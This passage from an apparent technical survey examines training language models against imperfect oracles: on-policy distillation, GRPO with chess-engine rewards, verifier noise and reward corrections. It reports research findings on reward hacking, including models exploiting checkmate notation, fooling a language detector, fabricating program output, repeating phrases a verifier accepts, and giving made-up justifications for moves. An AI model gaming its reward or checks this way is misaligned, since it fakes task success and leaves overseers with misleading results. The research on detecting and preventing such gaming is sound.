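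The measure adds up the loss over all the tokens, so longer answers tend to have higher totals. If the incorrect answers were shorter, their length could explain part of the result. When Li and colleagues averaged the teacher's scores per token on mathematics problems, a randomly chosen correct answer scored higher than an incorrect one about 73% to 75% of the time. The results are compatible, since the teachers in the table also did better on mathematics. But the 75% figure comes from the 7-billion-parameter teacher that failed to improve its student, so favouring correct answers overall doesn't guarantee useful training either.

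Thinking Machines Lab calls the reverse KL divergence "unhackable", in the sense that a low value always corresponds to behaviour to which the teacher assigns high probability. This does little to prevent wrong answers when the teacher assigns them high probability.

A teacher that would answer a question correctly can still give a wrong answer a good score. Thinking Machines Lab shows a student treating a trick question about ice cubes in a frying pan as plain arithmetic, without accounting for the ice melting. The teacher penalises the tokens that begin this line of reasoning but not the wrong final answer, because the preceding text makes that answer predictable. As in the cliff example, a student can match its teacher after it has already made the decisive mistake.

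Jiang, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Not Every Divergence Should Be Suppressed*, tried to measure the damage from a student's error directly, much as AggreVaTe does. They had the teacher continue from the error several times, and also go back and redo the faulty step. If continuing worked at least half the time, they kept the student's text for training. If continuing rarely worked but redoing the step did, they discarded the faulty step.

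In this small sample, the size of the disagreement between student and teacher predicted the better option less accurately than guessing. Students trained with the new rule solved 57.8% of 30 new competition problems, compared with 51.7% for the best alternative. That difference is about two problems, and the new rule used three times as many teacher tokens.

### The price of asking during training

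With behavioural cloning, the oracle can finish its work before training starts. DAgger and its successors need the oracle throughout training, because nobody knows in advance which states the learner will reach. Zhao and colleagues found that training on the student's text worked better per training step than reusing stored text and scores from the teacher, but took substantially more computation to reach the same accuracy.

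On-policy distillation in its standard form also needs the teacher's probabilities for the student's tokens, so a service that returns only finished text isn't enough. A suitable teacher may become unavailable. Thinking Machines Lab's training service no longer offers either model from the lab's original experiment, and the lab had to rewrite its published instructions for newer models. Anyone who needs a fixed oracle for a long project should keep their own copy of the model.

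The oracle must also give sensible answers in states that it would never enter on its own. Li and colleagues tested this by having a teacher continue long answers that a student had started. The teacher's accuracy was 37 percentage points higher than the student's when it took over after 1,000 tokens, but only 2 points higher after 16,000. This drop doesn't prove that the teacher's scores for individual tokens were wrong, because the test used only answers longer than 16,000 tokens, and many of those may already have been impossible to correct.

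But their training runs point to the same problem. Students did best with answers limited to 3,000 or 7,000 tokens, and did no better or even worse with limits of 10,000 and 15,000. In the longest runs, the student's choices became erratic first near the end of its answers, then closer to the beginning.

One response is to use the teacher's scores only near the start of each answer. *O²PD* (Zu, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) trained students on the first 20% and improved average accuracy by up to 5.29 points over standard on-policy distillation. The method also changes the loss, so the shorter range accounts for only part of that gain. In a separate test, training on the first 20% brought the student closer to the teacher in the other 80%, probably because a better start leads to more familiar text later.

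A tablebase's answer is correct however the players reached the position. A chess or Go engine can be less reliable in unusual positions, as KataGo's trouble with ring-shaped groups shows. Anyone auditing an oracle for DAgger should therefore test it on positions from the learner's own games, and repeat the audit as the learner changes.

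## Using the oracle as a reward

Stockfish evaluates chess moves, not text, so it can't be the teacher in on-policy distillation. If a language model reasons in writing and then names a move, Stockfish can score only the move, and reinforcement learning has to turn that one score into a training signal for the whole answer.

### Scoring a group of attempts

Most of the experiments below use *Group Relative Policy Optimization* (GRPO), which researchers at the AI company DeepSeek introduced in 2024, or a close variant. A training step works like this:

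1. The policy writes several answers to the same question, with enough randomness that they differ.
2. The oracle scores each answer.
3. The training program compares each score with the group's average.
4. It makes the answers with above-average scores more probable and the others less probable.

If rᵢ is the reward for attempt i, m is the group's mean reward and s is its standard deviation, the *advantage* of the attempt is

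Aᵢ = (rᵢ − m) / s.

Every token in the attempt then becomes more or less probable in proportion to Aᵢ.

Suppose four attempts at a chess puzzle end in four different moves, and the oracle estimates the chances of winning after these moves as 0.95, 0.40, 0.35 and 0.30. The mean is 0.50 and the standard deviation is 0.262, so the first attempt has an advantage of (0.95 − 0.50)/0.262 = 1.72. The table compares this graded reward with a right-or-wrong reward, which is 1 for the best move and 0 for any other.

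| Attempt | Graded reward | Advantage | Right-or-wrong reward | Advantage |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.95 | 1.72 | 1 | 1.73 |
| 2 | 0.40 | −0.38 | 0 | −0.58 |
| 3 | 0.35 | −0.57 | 0 | −0.58 |
| 4 | 0.30 | −0.76 | 0 | −0.58 |

The two rewards have almost the same effect here because one attempt found the solution. If the first attempt had also failed, with a move worth 0.35, all four right-or-wrong rewards would be 0. Every attempt would then have an advantage of 0, and the policy would learn nothing from the puzzle. The graded rewards would still differ, so the move worth 0.40 would get an advantage of 1.41 and the move worth 0.30 would get −1.41.

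However, dividing by s can amplify noise in the engine's estimates. Rewards of 0.51, 0.50, 0.50 and 0.49 would produce the same advantages, even though a difference of one percentage point may be just noise. Some variants of GRPO, such as Dr. GRPO, leave out the division.

### Graded and right-or-wrong rewards

*Can Large Language Models Develop Strategic Reasoning?* (Hwang, Lee and colleagues, 2025) compared the two kinds of reward on three language models with 3 to 8 billion parameters. Each prompt contained a puzzle position and the legal moves, and the model made eight attempts. The graded reward was the chance of winning that the largest ChessBench network predicted for the chosen move. Both versions also gave small rewards for using the right answer format and writing in English.

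The test set had 10,000 other puzzles, and a model had to find every move to solve one. Graded rewards generally led to higher accuracy. With right-or-wrong rewards, two of the three models failed to learn at all. But even the best models levelled off at 25–30%, compared with 66.5% for a chess model rated 1800. The runs lasted only 150 training steps, so they don't rule out slower progress later.

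In *ChessArena*, Liu, He and colleagues (2025) seem to have found the opposite. They first trained Qwen3-8B, an 8-billion-parameter model, on chess discussions and on analyses by other language models, and then applied GRPO with one of two rewards. The discrete reward gave 0.1 for the right format, 0.3 for a legal move and 0.6 for one of Stockfish's top three moves. The continuous reward was 1 − k/L, where k is the move's rank and L is the number of legal moves, plus 0.1 for the right format.

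The table shows the results on 1,000 positions when the prompt listed the legal moves. The last column compares the chance of winning after the model's move with the average over all legal moves, and counts an illegal move as −100%.

| Player | Legal moves | Top-three moves | Compared with the average legal move |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random player | 100% | 14.8% | −1.1% |
| Qwen3-8B before reinforcement learning | 96.9% | 23.4% | +15.1% |
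| With the discrete reward | 92.9% | 40.2% | +41.1% |
| With the continuous reward | 90.3% | 12.7% | −9.8% |

Liu and colleagues suggest that only the few best moves are worth learning, and that rewarding the model for the full ranking interferes with learning them.

The conflict is partly about terminology, because the "discrete" reward is also graded. It gives partial credit for format and legality. When the team removed that partial credit and rewarded only top moves, training soon collapsed. Both teams found that a reward for good moves alone can fail, and they disagree only about which kind of partial credit works.

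The continuous run also trained on fewer positions, 10,000 compared with 56,000 for the final discrete run. Less training could explain a smaller improvement, but not why the model got worse.

A more promising explanation is that the continuous reward depended on rank. If the four moves in the earlier example rank 1st, 2nd, 5th and 10th out of 30, their rewards are 0.97, 0.93, 0.83 and 0.67, and their advantages are 1.00, 0.71, −0.14 and −1.57. The second attempt is now strongly encouraged, although its move cuts the chance of winning from 95% to 40%. Liu and colleagues trained on ordinary positions, where the opposite problem arises. Several moves may be almost equally good but still get different rewards because their ranks differ.

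But rank-based rewards have worked elsewhere. Hwang and colleagues tried one on puzzles, and it did about as well as the reward based on winning chances. (The formula in their paper would give the best move 0, which is presumably a mistake.) *How Reasoning Evolves from Post-Training Data* (Dionisopoulos, Majamaki and Ammanabrolu, 2026) also scored moves by rank in one of its four training tasks, and its model's moves improved considerably. But when the model was trained on that task alone, there was more *reward hacking*, where a model raises its reward without getting better at the intended task.

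Something similar may have happened in the continuous run. Illegal moves account for almost all of the −9.8% in the table, so the model's legal moves were about as good as random ones. Yet when the prompt did not list the legal moves, the share of legal answers rose from 66.3% before reinforcement learning to 84.0% after it. An average legal move earns about half a point for rank and an illegal one presumably earns nothing, so the model could have raised its reward by playing legal but mediocre moves. The discrete reward gives such a move only 0.3 and a good move another 0.6.

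Nobody has tested the same rewards on the same model and positions, so this remains a guess. One failed run is weak evidence against graded rewards in general.

### Why a good oracle may fail to teach

With a right-or-wrong reward, a better oracle can't help a learner whose attempts all fail. If a policy solves a puzzle with probability p, eight independent attempts all fail with probability (1 − p)⁸. That is 92% for p = 1%, 43% for p = 10%, and less than 2% for p = 40%.

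A graded reward helps only if the oracle can parse the answer. In *Correct Answers from Sound Reasoning* (Kim, Wang and colleagues, 2026), a model with 1.7 billion parameters never produced an answer in the required format, so its accuracy stayed at zero throughout training. When the team first trained it on examples of the format, the same kind of reinforcement learning raised its accuracy to 51.4%. Larger models, with 4 and 8 billion parameters, reached 52.6% and 50.7% without this preparation.

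Hwang and colleagues attribute their plateau to missing chess knowledge. They gave the original models a position and up to five moves and asked for the resulting position, and none of the models ever answered correctly. The versions trained to follow instructions chose the better of two moves 52% to 54% of the time, barely better than guessing.

Before reinforcement learning, the team also tried to improve the models' reasoning with 1,000 chess analyses by OpenAI's o3. The models then wrote more thorough analyses but levelled off at a similar accuracy, and one did worse than before.

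Tang and colleagues had more success with explanations based on an engine's analysis, a method they call *Master Distillation*. They prompted Gemini 3 Flash to explain each of Stockfish's lines for their puzzle solver, a small model, in 4 to 10 sentences, as if Gemini were finding the solution itself. The prompt also included the opponent's last move, the puzzle's difficulty and its tactical themes, such as a *fork*, where one piece attacks two others. The small model did not receive any of these hints.

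The team used about 40,000 puzzles for imitation and another 40,000 for reinforcement learning, and sampled rare themes more often so that the model would see enough of them. After imitation, the model solved about two puzzles in five, so there were plenty of successful attempts for a right-or-wrong reward to reinforce. Its final score was 48.1%, higher than Gemini 3 Flash's own 40.8%. This was possible because the solutions in the training text came from Stockfish.

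These results don't show exactly what was wrong with the earlier approach, because Tang and colleagues used 40 times as many explanations, based them on engine analysis, and started from a newer model. Their test was also easier in one respect, since it counted only the first move of each solution. But QUEEN, an equally small chess model by Bhaskar and colleagues, reached a high rating, so the plateau isn't a limit of small language models in general.

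Shen, Li and colleagues (2026) studied the effect of earlier knowledge more systematically in *Understanding Reasoning from Pretraining to Post-Training*. They first trained models with 5 million to 1 billion parameters to predict the moves in human games, a stage called *pretraining*. The models then learned to write out possible continuations before choosing a move. In the last stage, reinforcement learning, the models earned a reward only if they found every move of a puzzle's solution.

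The team ran 36 combinations of pretraining and reinforcement learning. The better a model predicted human moves after pretraining, the more puzzles it solved after reinforcement learning. The rank correlation was between 0.93 and 0.99, depending on the amount of reinforcement learning. Models that had seen more games also improved faster.

This affects how to divide a fixed amount of computation between pretraining and reinforcement learning. When the total was small, nearly all of it was best used for pretraining. As the total for a model with 20 million parameters grew, the best share for reinforcement learning rose from 5% to 32%. The relationship between pretraining and later scores was similar in mathematics, but the evidence there comes from only one model, tested at different stages of its pretraining.

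Reinforcement learning raised the share of puzzles that a model solved in one attempt. For the larger models, however, the share solved at least once in 16 attempts hardly changed and sometimes fell slightly. Most of the improvement therefore came from more reliably solving puzzles that the model could already solve some of the time.

Changes in move probabilities help explain this. On easy puzzles, training mostly raised the probability of correct moves that the model already ranked highly. On hard ones, it sometimes lifted a correct move from a probability below 5% into the top three, but it also made some wrong moves more likely. A right-or-wrong reward never gives a wrong move a positive advantage, so the wrong moves probably became more likely because of training on other puzzles where similar moves were correct.

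Tang and colleagues' results may show the same pattern. Reinforcement learning raised accuracy on beginner puzzles from 51% to 65% but lowered it on expert puzzles from 26% to 22%. With only 100 puzzles at each level, the drop could easily be due to chance.

### What a reward for the final move leaves unchecked

GRPO gives every token in an attempt the same advantage. If an attempt contains a false statement about the position but ends with the right move, training reinforces the false statement too.

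Kim and colleagues measured the effect on two models with 8 billion parameters each. They first trained each model on 10,000 analyses in a fixed format that compares three candidate moves and gives a win rate for each. Then they applied GRPO with a graded reward for the final move. The table shows how often the model found the best move, the average error in its stated win rates, and how often it chose the move it had given the highest win rate. The rows marked "claims checked" show results with the team's remedy, described below.

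| Model and training | Best move found | Error in win rates (percentage points) | Choice matches win rates |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3, imitation only | 21.2% | 31.0 | 96.1% |
| Qwen3, final move rewarded | 53.4% | 45.2 | 72.1% |
| Qwen3, claims checked | 53.6% | 21.8 | 97.8% |
| Llama, imitation only | 21.5% | 34.6 | 97.8% |
| Llama, final move rewarded | 54.1% | 73.2 | 31.2% |
| Llama, claims checked | 54.5% | 28.6 | 98.5% |

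When only the final move earned a reward, the Llama model became much better at finding the best move, but the error in its estimated win rates rose by 112%. The move it chose agreed with those estimates less than a third of the time, down from nearly always.

Some of this deterioration may come from missing win rates rather than wrong ones, because a missing win rate counts as an error of 100 points. If the Llama model had stayed as accurate as before but left out 59% of its win rates, its average error would also be 73.2 points. Qwen3 did start to leave out moves, comparing an average of 1.65 different ones instead of 2.19. The error of the smaller Qwen3 models reached about 100 points, which suggests that they had almost completely stopped stating win rates. Omitting win rates still makes an analysis worse, but it doesn't mislead the reader the way false win rates do.

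Models can also find shortcuts to the right move. Standard chess notation marks checkmate with "#" and check with "+", so a list of legal moves reveals some of the solutions. When Kim and colleagues trained models on the final move alone, the models relied on the "#" sign. Hwang and colleagues' prompts also contained these signs, and their models learned much less after a switch to a notation without them. The researchers suspect this is because the models had seen the standard notation more often in pretraining, but the loss of these clues could be another reason.

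Longer reasoning didn't guarantee better answers. In one model that Kim and colleagues trained only on the final move, answers of 256 to 512 tokens were right 86% of the time, and those above 1,024 tokens only 27%. Harder puzzles may lead to longer answers, so length itself may not have caused the errors. But when the team halved the maximum length to 1,024 tokens, the model's answers settled at about 200 tokens and were about as accurate as before. Much of the longer text evidently hadn't helped it choose a move.

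### Checking each claim against the engine

Kim and colleagues' remedy, *verifiable process supervision*, rewards the claims in the analysis as well as the final move. The fixed format is essential because it lets a simple program find each claim without another language model to interpret the text. The program checks seven kinds of claim:

- the win rate after a move
- the advantage in pawns
- the expected continuation
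- whether the move captures a piece, and which one
- whether it gives check
- whether it leads to a forced mate
- whether the final choice is the move with the highest stated win rate.

The last of these compares the answer only with itself. The others compare it with the rules of chess or Stockfish's analysis.

Numerical claims can earn partial credit. A win rate earns the full reward of 1 if it is within 0.1 percentage points of Stockfish's figure, and nothing if it is more than 10 points away. In between, an error of d points earns

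r = 1 − (d − 0.1) / (10 − 0.1).

If the model states 82% and Stockfish's figure is 87%, the error is 5 points and the reward is 1 − 4.9/9.9, or about 0.51. The continuation must start with the move under discussion. The next four moves have weights of 0.4, 0.3, 0.2 and 0.1, so earlier mistakes reduce the reward more. A missing claim gets zero reward, which removes the incentive to say less.

The total reward is the sum of the rewards for the format, the final move and the claims. The claims reward is a weighted average over seven kinds of claim, each starting with a weight of about 14%. During training, the program keeps a running average of the model's reward for each kind and gives more weight to those with the most room for improvement. The models soon learned to recognise checks, so the weight for that claim fell to the minimum of 5%, while the weight for continuations rose to 24%.

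These changing weights helped most when the model had first imitated 1 million analyses instead of 10,000, reducing the error in win rates by 15% compared with fixed weights.

As the table shows, checking the claims reversed the damage without making the models worse at finding the best move. The error in win rates fell below its level before reinforcement learning, and the models' choices almost always matched their stated win rates. Predicted continuations improved only slightly, probably because they require a deep search.

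Three language models acting as judges also scored these analyses higher than those of equally accurate models trained only on the final move (3.42 versus 2.58 out of 5 for Qwen3). But the models trained only on the final move had never learned the fixed format, so the higher scores may reflect clearer presentation as well as sounder analysis.

The checks also can't show how a model chose its move. A model that picked a move first and then gave it the highest win rate would pass the consistency check every time. The method covers only claims that fit the format and that an engine can judge, so a sentence about a long-term plan gets no reward, whether it is true or false.

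Dionisopoulos and colleagues tried to keep the model's reasoning consistent with its answer, without checking individual claims, by changing what the model imitated before reinforcement learning. One version of a 7-billion-parameter model learned to name the best move immediately. Another learned to write out the best line of play for 4 to 6 half-moves and state how much it would change the engine's evaluation. During reinforcement learning, both versions had to reason before answering but earned rewards only for their answers.

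The two versions ended up about equally strong, but the first often gave reasoning that had little to do with the move it chose, as judged by a language model. The researchers suggest that it could already pick good moves without being able to explain them, so it made up a justification. The version that had learned whole lines gave reasoning that mostly matched its moves, and its training was more stable.

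Learning whole lines isn't always enough, however. Kim and colleagues' models also imitated analyses containing continuations and evaluations, but the models still became inconsistent when rewarded only for the final move. The two teams used different data, training tasks and measures of consistency, so it isn't clear which difference mattered.

The two groups also found different effects on factual accuracy. Dionisopoulos and colleagues found that rewarding correct answers also reduced false statements about the position. Kim and colleagues found mixed results even within one model. When they rewarded only the final move, Qwen3's accuracy at recognising checks rose from 65% to 94%, but its accuracy at describing captures fell from 40% to 22%.

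## What the oracle's errors do to training

A verifier can also accept a wrong final answer, and training then rewards the mistake. Suppose a policy makes 1,000 attempts at a set of problems, and 100 of the attempts are right. If the verifier accepts 90% of the 100 right answers and 10% of the 900 wrong ones, it accepts 90 of each, so half of the rewarded answers are wrong.

Learning can still succeed because GRPO compares each reward with the average. The mean reward here is 0.18 and the standard deviation is 0.384. A right answer's advantage averages (0.9 − 0.18)/0.384 = 1.87, and a wrong answer's averages (0.1 − 0.18)/0.384 = −0.21. Right answers therefore become more probable on average, even though training also reinforces the 90 wrong answers the oracle accepted. The share of rewarded answers that are wrong falls as the policy improves, reaching 10% once half of its attempts are right.

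### Why the sign of J decides the direction

The *true-positive rate* (TPR) is the share of right answers the verifier accepts, and the *false-positive rate* (FPR) is the share of wrong answers it accepts. Statisticians call the difference, J = TPR − FPR, *Youden's index*. It is 1 for a perfect verifier, 0 for one that accepts right and wrong answers equally often, and negative for one that accepts wrong answers more often than right ones. In the example, J is 0.9 − 0.1 = 0.8.

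*Checking the Checkers* (Gupta and Joshi, 2026), a survey of 58 studies, gives error rates for two verifiers on the same mathematics problems. A rule-based checker rejected 10.4% of right answers and accepted no wrong ones, so its J was about 0.90. A language model judge rejected 16.2% of right answers and accepted 33.6% of wrong ones, so its J was about 0.50.

Rad, Filom and colleagues (2026), in *Rate or Fate?*, prove in a simplified model of GRPO that the sign of J alone determines whether a policy gets better or worse. Let p be the probability that an attempt is wrong. The argument has four steps:

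1. The mean reward is q = (1 − p) × TPR + p × FPR, and the standard deviation is σ = √(q(1 − q)).
2. The average advantage is (TPR − q)/σ for a right answer and (FPR − q)/σ for a wrong one. The difference between them is J/σ.
3. The policy computes p from a raw score z, with p = 1/(1 + e^(−z)). An average training step lowers z in proportion to p(1 − p) × J/σ.
4. A small change in z changes p by p(1 − p) times as much.

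Together, these give the rate at which p changes during training:

dp/dt = −η × (J/σ) × p²(1 − p)²

Here η is the learning rate. Every factor except J is positive as long as the policy gets some attempts right and some wrong. If J is positive, wrong answers therefore become rarer and eventually disappear. If J is negative, they eventually replace the right ones, and if J is 0, the policy drifts without improving. Rad and colleagues also trained a model with 3 billion parameters to write Python code, and its accuracy rose when J was positive and fell when J was negative.

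The value of J affects only the speed of training. But training can run at different speeds with two verifiers that have the same J, because σ depends on which errors they make. Suppose J is 0.3 and 15% of attempts are right. With an FPR of 10% and a *false-negative rate* (the share of right answers rejected) of 60%, J/σ is 0.85. Swapping the two error rates lowers it to 0.63. When 85% of attempts are right, the swap raises J/σ instead, so in this model false positives slow training more than false negatives do at the start, and less at the end.

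This fits the coding experiment, where most attempts were wrong. Gupta and Joshi report that the policy scored 20.8 without noise. With J at 0.3, it scored 16.0 when most errors were false negatives and 14.6 when most were false positives.

### How much random noise costs

If noise only slows learning, enough training should make up for it. Researchers disagree about whether this holds in practice, partly because they add different kinds of noise.

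Plesner, Guzmán and Athalye (2026), in *An Imperfect Verifier is Good Enough*, trained an 8-billion-parameter model on basic Python problems. For each question, they reversed the test results of all attempts together with a fixed probability, the noise rate. At noise rates from 5% to 20%, the average reward on new problems stayed within 0.01 of the noise-free result of 0.890 out of 1. At 30% it was about 0.02 lower than the noise-free result, and from 40% it dropped substantially.

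In this experiment, 15% noise did little harm, but the results are less precise than the title suggests. At 20% noise, the 95% confidence interval runs from a loss of 2.9 points to a gain of 1.8.

The noise was also unusually mild. Reversing a whole group's rewards reverses every advantage, so with 15% noise the average advantage keeps its sign and 70% of its original size (0.85 − 0.15). Reversing one attempt's reward can also change how the attempts in a group rank against each other. When Plesner and colleagues reversed individual attempts' rewards at a rate of 10%, the best reward fell from 0.900 to 0.864, compared with 0.891 when they reversed whole groups. They also redrew the noise each time a question came up, so no wrong answer earned a reward consistently. They say their experiments don't model a verifier with persistent blind spots.

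Mitsuhashi, Chen and colleagues (2026) tested whether more computation can compensate for noise in *Quantifying Empirical Compute-Supervision Tradeoffs in RLVR*. They trained two small models on school-level mathematics problems, using false-positive and false-negative rates from 0 to 50% and 8, 16 or 32 attempts per question. More attempts helped at every noise level, but the gap between noisy and clean training remained.

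Under the formula they fitted to the larger model's results, doubling the number of attempts raises accuracy by about 3.4 points. Setting both error rates to 30% lowers it by about 1 point, and setting both to 40% lowers it by about 18. Plesner and colleagues' experiment showed much the same pattern, though they drew the opposite conclusions.

The formula is only a rough guide, because Mitsuhashi and colleagues ran each setting once. It even predicts that a verifier with a false-positive rate of 30% would beat a perfect one by more than 8 points. The formula also hardly supports their conclusion that false negatives do more harm than false positives, since it predicts that a verifier with no false positives and a false-negative rate of 27% would beat a perfect one by about 8 points.

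The study also doesn't refute Rad and colleagues' model, which is about longer training, because Mitsuhashi and colleagues varied the number of attempts per question and always went through the questions once. They also used a penalty that keeps the policy close to its starting point, and Gupta and Joshi note that the theory predicts a lasting gap with such a penalty. In an extra test, 64 attempts per question with error rates of 30% gave better results than 4 attempts with a perfect verifier, so more computation can sometimes compensate for the verifier's errors.

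How much error training can tolerate also depends on the policy. Gupta and Joshi describe an experiment by Lv and colleagues in which a Qwen model scored 72.0% after training with the rewards for 40% of questions reversed, close to the 75.9% it reached without noise. A Llama model of similar size collapsed when 30% were reversed, although J was still 0.4. *When Can LLMs Learn to Reason with Weak Supervision?* (2026) traces such differences to pretraining. After further pretraining on mathematics, a Llama model responded to reinforcement learning much as Qwen models do.

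Some of the apparent tolerance may not be real. In another experiment in the survey, random rewards raised a Qwen mathematics model's score on the MATH-500 test by 21.4 points, compared with 29.1 for correct rewards. Given the first 60% of each problem's text, the same model reproduced the rest for 54.6% of the problems, while a Llama model did so for 3.8%. The Qwen model had probably seen the test in pretraining, so almost any reward could have brought out what it had already learned. Researchers still disagree about how much of the gain this explains.

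### When the reference answer is wrong

Many verifiers compare an attempt with a stored answer. If that answer is wrong, the verifier rejects every correct attempt and accepts every attempt that gives the same wrong answer. An engine has the same effect if it always names a particular losing move as the best one in a given position.

When a question's reference answer is wrong, TPR is 0, so J can't be positive. Suppose 80% of reference answers are right, and J = 1 for those questions. The other 20% are wrong, and each matches 30% of the wrong attempts, so J = −0.3 for those. The average J is 0.74, but on a fifth of the questions training pushes the policy towards the wrong reference answer.

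Zhu and Kang (2026), in *Noisy Data is Destructive to Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards*, re-examined a well-known claim by Shao and colleagues that models learn well even when every reference answer is wrong. Shao and colleagues had used a Qwen model's incorrect solutions as reference answers, and training on them gave a MATH-500 score within 5% of the score from training on clean data.

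When Zhu and Kang checked 20 of these supposedly wrong answers, they found that 8 were right. Some problems had several valid answers but only one on record. In other cases, the checking program did not recognise an equivalent answer in a different form. They used GPT-5 Pro, a symbolic checker and checks by hand to remove 16.4% of the dataset.

Training on the remaining answers, all of them wrong, gave scores 8.5 to 10 points below clean training, no better than rewarding the model only for putting its answer in a box. Even with 10% of the answers wrong, scores averaged 1.5 points lower than with clean training. The policy also earned about two and a half times as much reward on the wrong answers as on clean data, because the reference answers were mistakes the same model already tended to make. Zhu and Kang call this a "confirmation bias loop".

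Another experiment used random numbers as reference answers. These match very few attempts, so J should be close to 0 and the policy should stop improving. Instead, its accuracy fell 6.7 to 27.8 points below the untrained model's, which the simple theory doesn't explain.

Wrong answers written by people did similar damage. Zhu and Kang took 600 examples from a dataset for turning questions into database queries and corrected 372 of them. Across five models, training on the original examples gave accuracy 5.7 to 12.1 points lower than training on the corrected ones.

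### Correcting the reward

If we know the oracle's error rates, we can try to undo the errors' average effect. In *Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable yet Noisy Rewards under Imperfect Verifiers*, Cai, Wang and colleagues (2025) propose two ways to do this, which they call the backward and forward corrections.

The *backward correction* replaces the reward r with one that is right on average:

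r′ = (r − FPR) / J

With the error rates from the opening example, an accepted answer gets a reward of (1 − 0.1)/0.8 = 1.125 and a rejected one gets (0 − 0.1)/0.8 = −0.125. The average reward is then 0.9 × 1.125 − 0.1 × 0.125 = 1 for a right answer and 0.1 × 1.125 − 0.9 × 0.125 = 0 for a wrong one, the same as with a perfect verifier.

The correction becomes unstable when J is small. If both error rates are 45%, J is 0.1, and the corrected rewards are 5.5 and −4.5. They still average 1 for correct outputs and 0 for incorrect ones, but a single lucky or unlucky verdict can have a very large effect on training.

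The *forward correction* needs only the false-negative rate, f. It can give accepted answers a weight of f and rejected ones a weight of −(1 − f). If the false-negative and false-positive rates are both 0.1, the average weight is 0.9 × 0.1 − 0.1 × 0.9 = 0 for a right answer and 0.1 × 0.1 − 0.9 × 0.9 = −0.8, or −J, for a wrong one. The average update has the same direction as with a perfect verifier, and false positives only make it smaller. Cai and colleagues found this version more stable under heavy noise.

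In GRPO, either correction has to come after reward normalisation. The backward correction only shifts and scales the rewards, so normalisation, which subtracts the mean and divides by the standard deviation, would cancel it.

A small language model can help estimate the false-negative rate during training by rechecking some of the rejected answers, about 10% according to Gupta and Joshi. In an experiment where false negatives depended on the answer's format, the forward correction raised the score from 20.4 to 31.2. With real verifiers, the gains were only 1.2 to 2.8 points. *Noise-corrected GRPO* also estimates the error rates before correcting for them, which raised scores on mathematics by up to 6.7 points.

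Both methods assume that all right answers are equally likely to be rejected and all wrong answers are equally likely to be accepted. Wrong reference answers break this assumption. Zhu and Kang gave the forward correction the true noise rate on data where half of the reference answers were wrong, and found no consistent improvement. They found none with four other variants of GRPO either, and all five scored 3.1 to 7.3 points below training on clean data. A correction based on an average error rate doesn't identify which questions have a negative J.

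### Errors that a policy can learn to trigger

Random errors strike whatever the policy does, but a policy can learn to produce or avoid the property that triggers a systematic error.

In *Delay, Plateau, or Collapse*, Egashira, Vero and colleagues (2026) added both types of error to an otherwise perfect verifier. They trained a 1.7-billion-parameter Qwen3 model and a 7-billion-parameter OLMo 3 model to add and subtract long decimal numbers. The table shows the share of attempts that were correct on 500 new problems after up to 500 training steps.

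| Errors built into the verifier | Qwen3 | OLMo 3 |
|---|---|---|
| None | 85.6% | 93.5% |
| Rejects half of right answers at random | 84.1% | 80.0% |
| Accepts half of wrong answers at random | 82.2% | 87.4% |
| Rejects right answers in a common format | 85.2% | 93.0% |
| Accepts answers within 10% of the right number | 69.2% | 54.3% |
| Accepts any answer containing a certain word (A) | 64.3% | 54.3% |
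| Accepts any answer containing another word (B) | 0.6% | 2.0% |

Before training, the models got 20.6% and 16.2% right, so word B left them far worse than they started.

Random errors mostly delayed learning, although OLMo 3 was still 13.5 points behind when the verifier rejected half of its right answers. Systematic false negatives did little lasting harm when the policy could learn to avoid them. In an extreme test, the verifier rejected every answer written in English, which at first meant nearly all of them. Qwen3 learned to answer in Chinese, and OLMo 3 learned to fool the language detector. Both then improved, but later than usual. A policy can't avoid false negatives that cover an entire subject, so it learns nothing about that subject.

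Systematic false positives are more dangerous because the policy learns to produce them. When the verifier accepted approximate answers, its false-positive rate climbed to nearly 100% by about step 50. Almost every attempt then earned the same reward, so the advantages were close to 0 and learning stalled. J then depends on the policy as well as the verifier. For example, if 5% of wrong answers contain an accepted word when training begins, J starts at 0.95, close to perfect, and falls to 0 once every answer contains the word.

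This explains why learning stalls, but not why word B destroyed the policy's abilities while word A didn't. That difference arose because training reinforced the behaviour that comes with each word as well as the word itself. Word A naturally occurs at the start of a properly worked solution, and the policy learned to open its solutions with it. Word B goes with writing program code, which the policy couldn't run, so it learned to make up the output.

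Egashira and colleagues measure this with the *conditional advantage* of a property, which is the average advantage that a perfect verifier would give to the attempts that have it. Suppose two of four attempts are right, so the four true advantages are 1, 1, −1 and −1. A phrase that appears only in the two right attempts has a conditional advantage of 1. If it appears in one right and one wrong attempt, its conditional advantage is 0.

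The team then trained 51 separate policies, each with a verifier that accepted any answer containing a particular three-word phrase. Four of the results show the pattern:

| Attempts with the phrase before training | Conditional advantage | Final share of right answers |
|---|---|---|
| 12.1% | 0.27 | 68% |
| 5.1% | 0.21 | 72% |
| 5.9% | −0.14 | 89% |
| 12.8% | −0.13 | 2% |

Phrases that go with right answers spread during training, even if they are rare at first, and learning stalls before reaching its full potential. If phrases that go with wrong answers are common, the policy adopts them before it has learned the task, and it collapses. Rare ones tend to disappear, presumably because ordinary right answers soon earn the same reward and are more common.

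A verifier's initial error rate therefore poorly predicts the result of training. In the clearest test, the team halved the range of approximate answers the verifier accepted, keeping only the half above the right answer or only the half below it. This verifier made fewer errors at the start but did more damage, especially to OLMo 3. A two-sided range rewards answers scattered around the right one, whereas a one-sided range steadily pulls the policy towards overestimating or underestimating.

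The outcome also depends on the policy. A model already trained to follow instructions never used word B, so it learned normally. But it collapsed at most settings when the oracle accepted approximate answers, an error that only stalled the other models.

These errors were artificial and involved simple arithmetic, but language models acting as judges have similar weaknesses. Gupta and Joshi describe a run in which the judge tended to accept answers that began like reasoning, regardless of what followed. By the end, 94% of the policy's outputs contained only such an opening. With another judge, 5 of 10 runs collapsed, mostly into empty answers.

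### Leaky tests in practice

If systematic false positives are dangerous, training on ordinary software tests should go badly, because these tests accept the same wrong programs every time. Zhang (2026) tested this directly in July 2026 in *When the Reward Suite Is Leaky*, and committed to the main analysis before collecting the data.

Zhang trained a coding model with 1.5 billion parameters on 250 Python tasks. In five runs, a program earned a reward if it passed the task's original tests (about three). In five others, it had to pass a separate set of about 105 tests instead. Zhang then used the larger set to score both groups on 292 new tasks.

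Policies trained on the original tests earned 8.37 points more reward during training, but did only 0.20 points worse on the new tasks. The 90% confidence interval runs from 0.42 points better to 0.74 points worse. Both groups did better than the untrained model.

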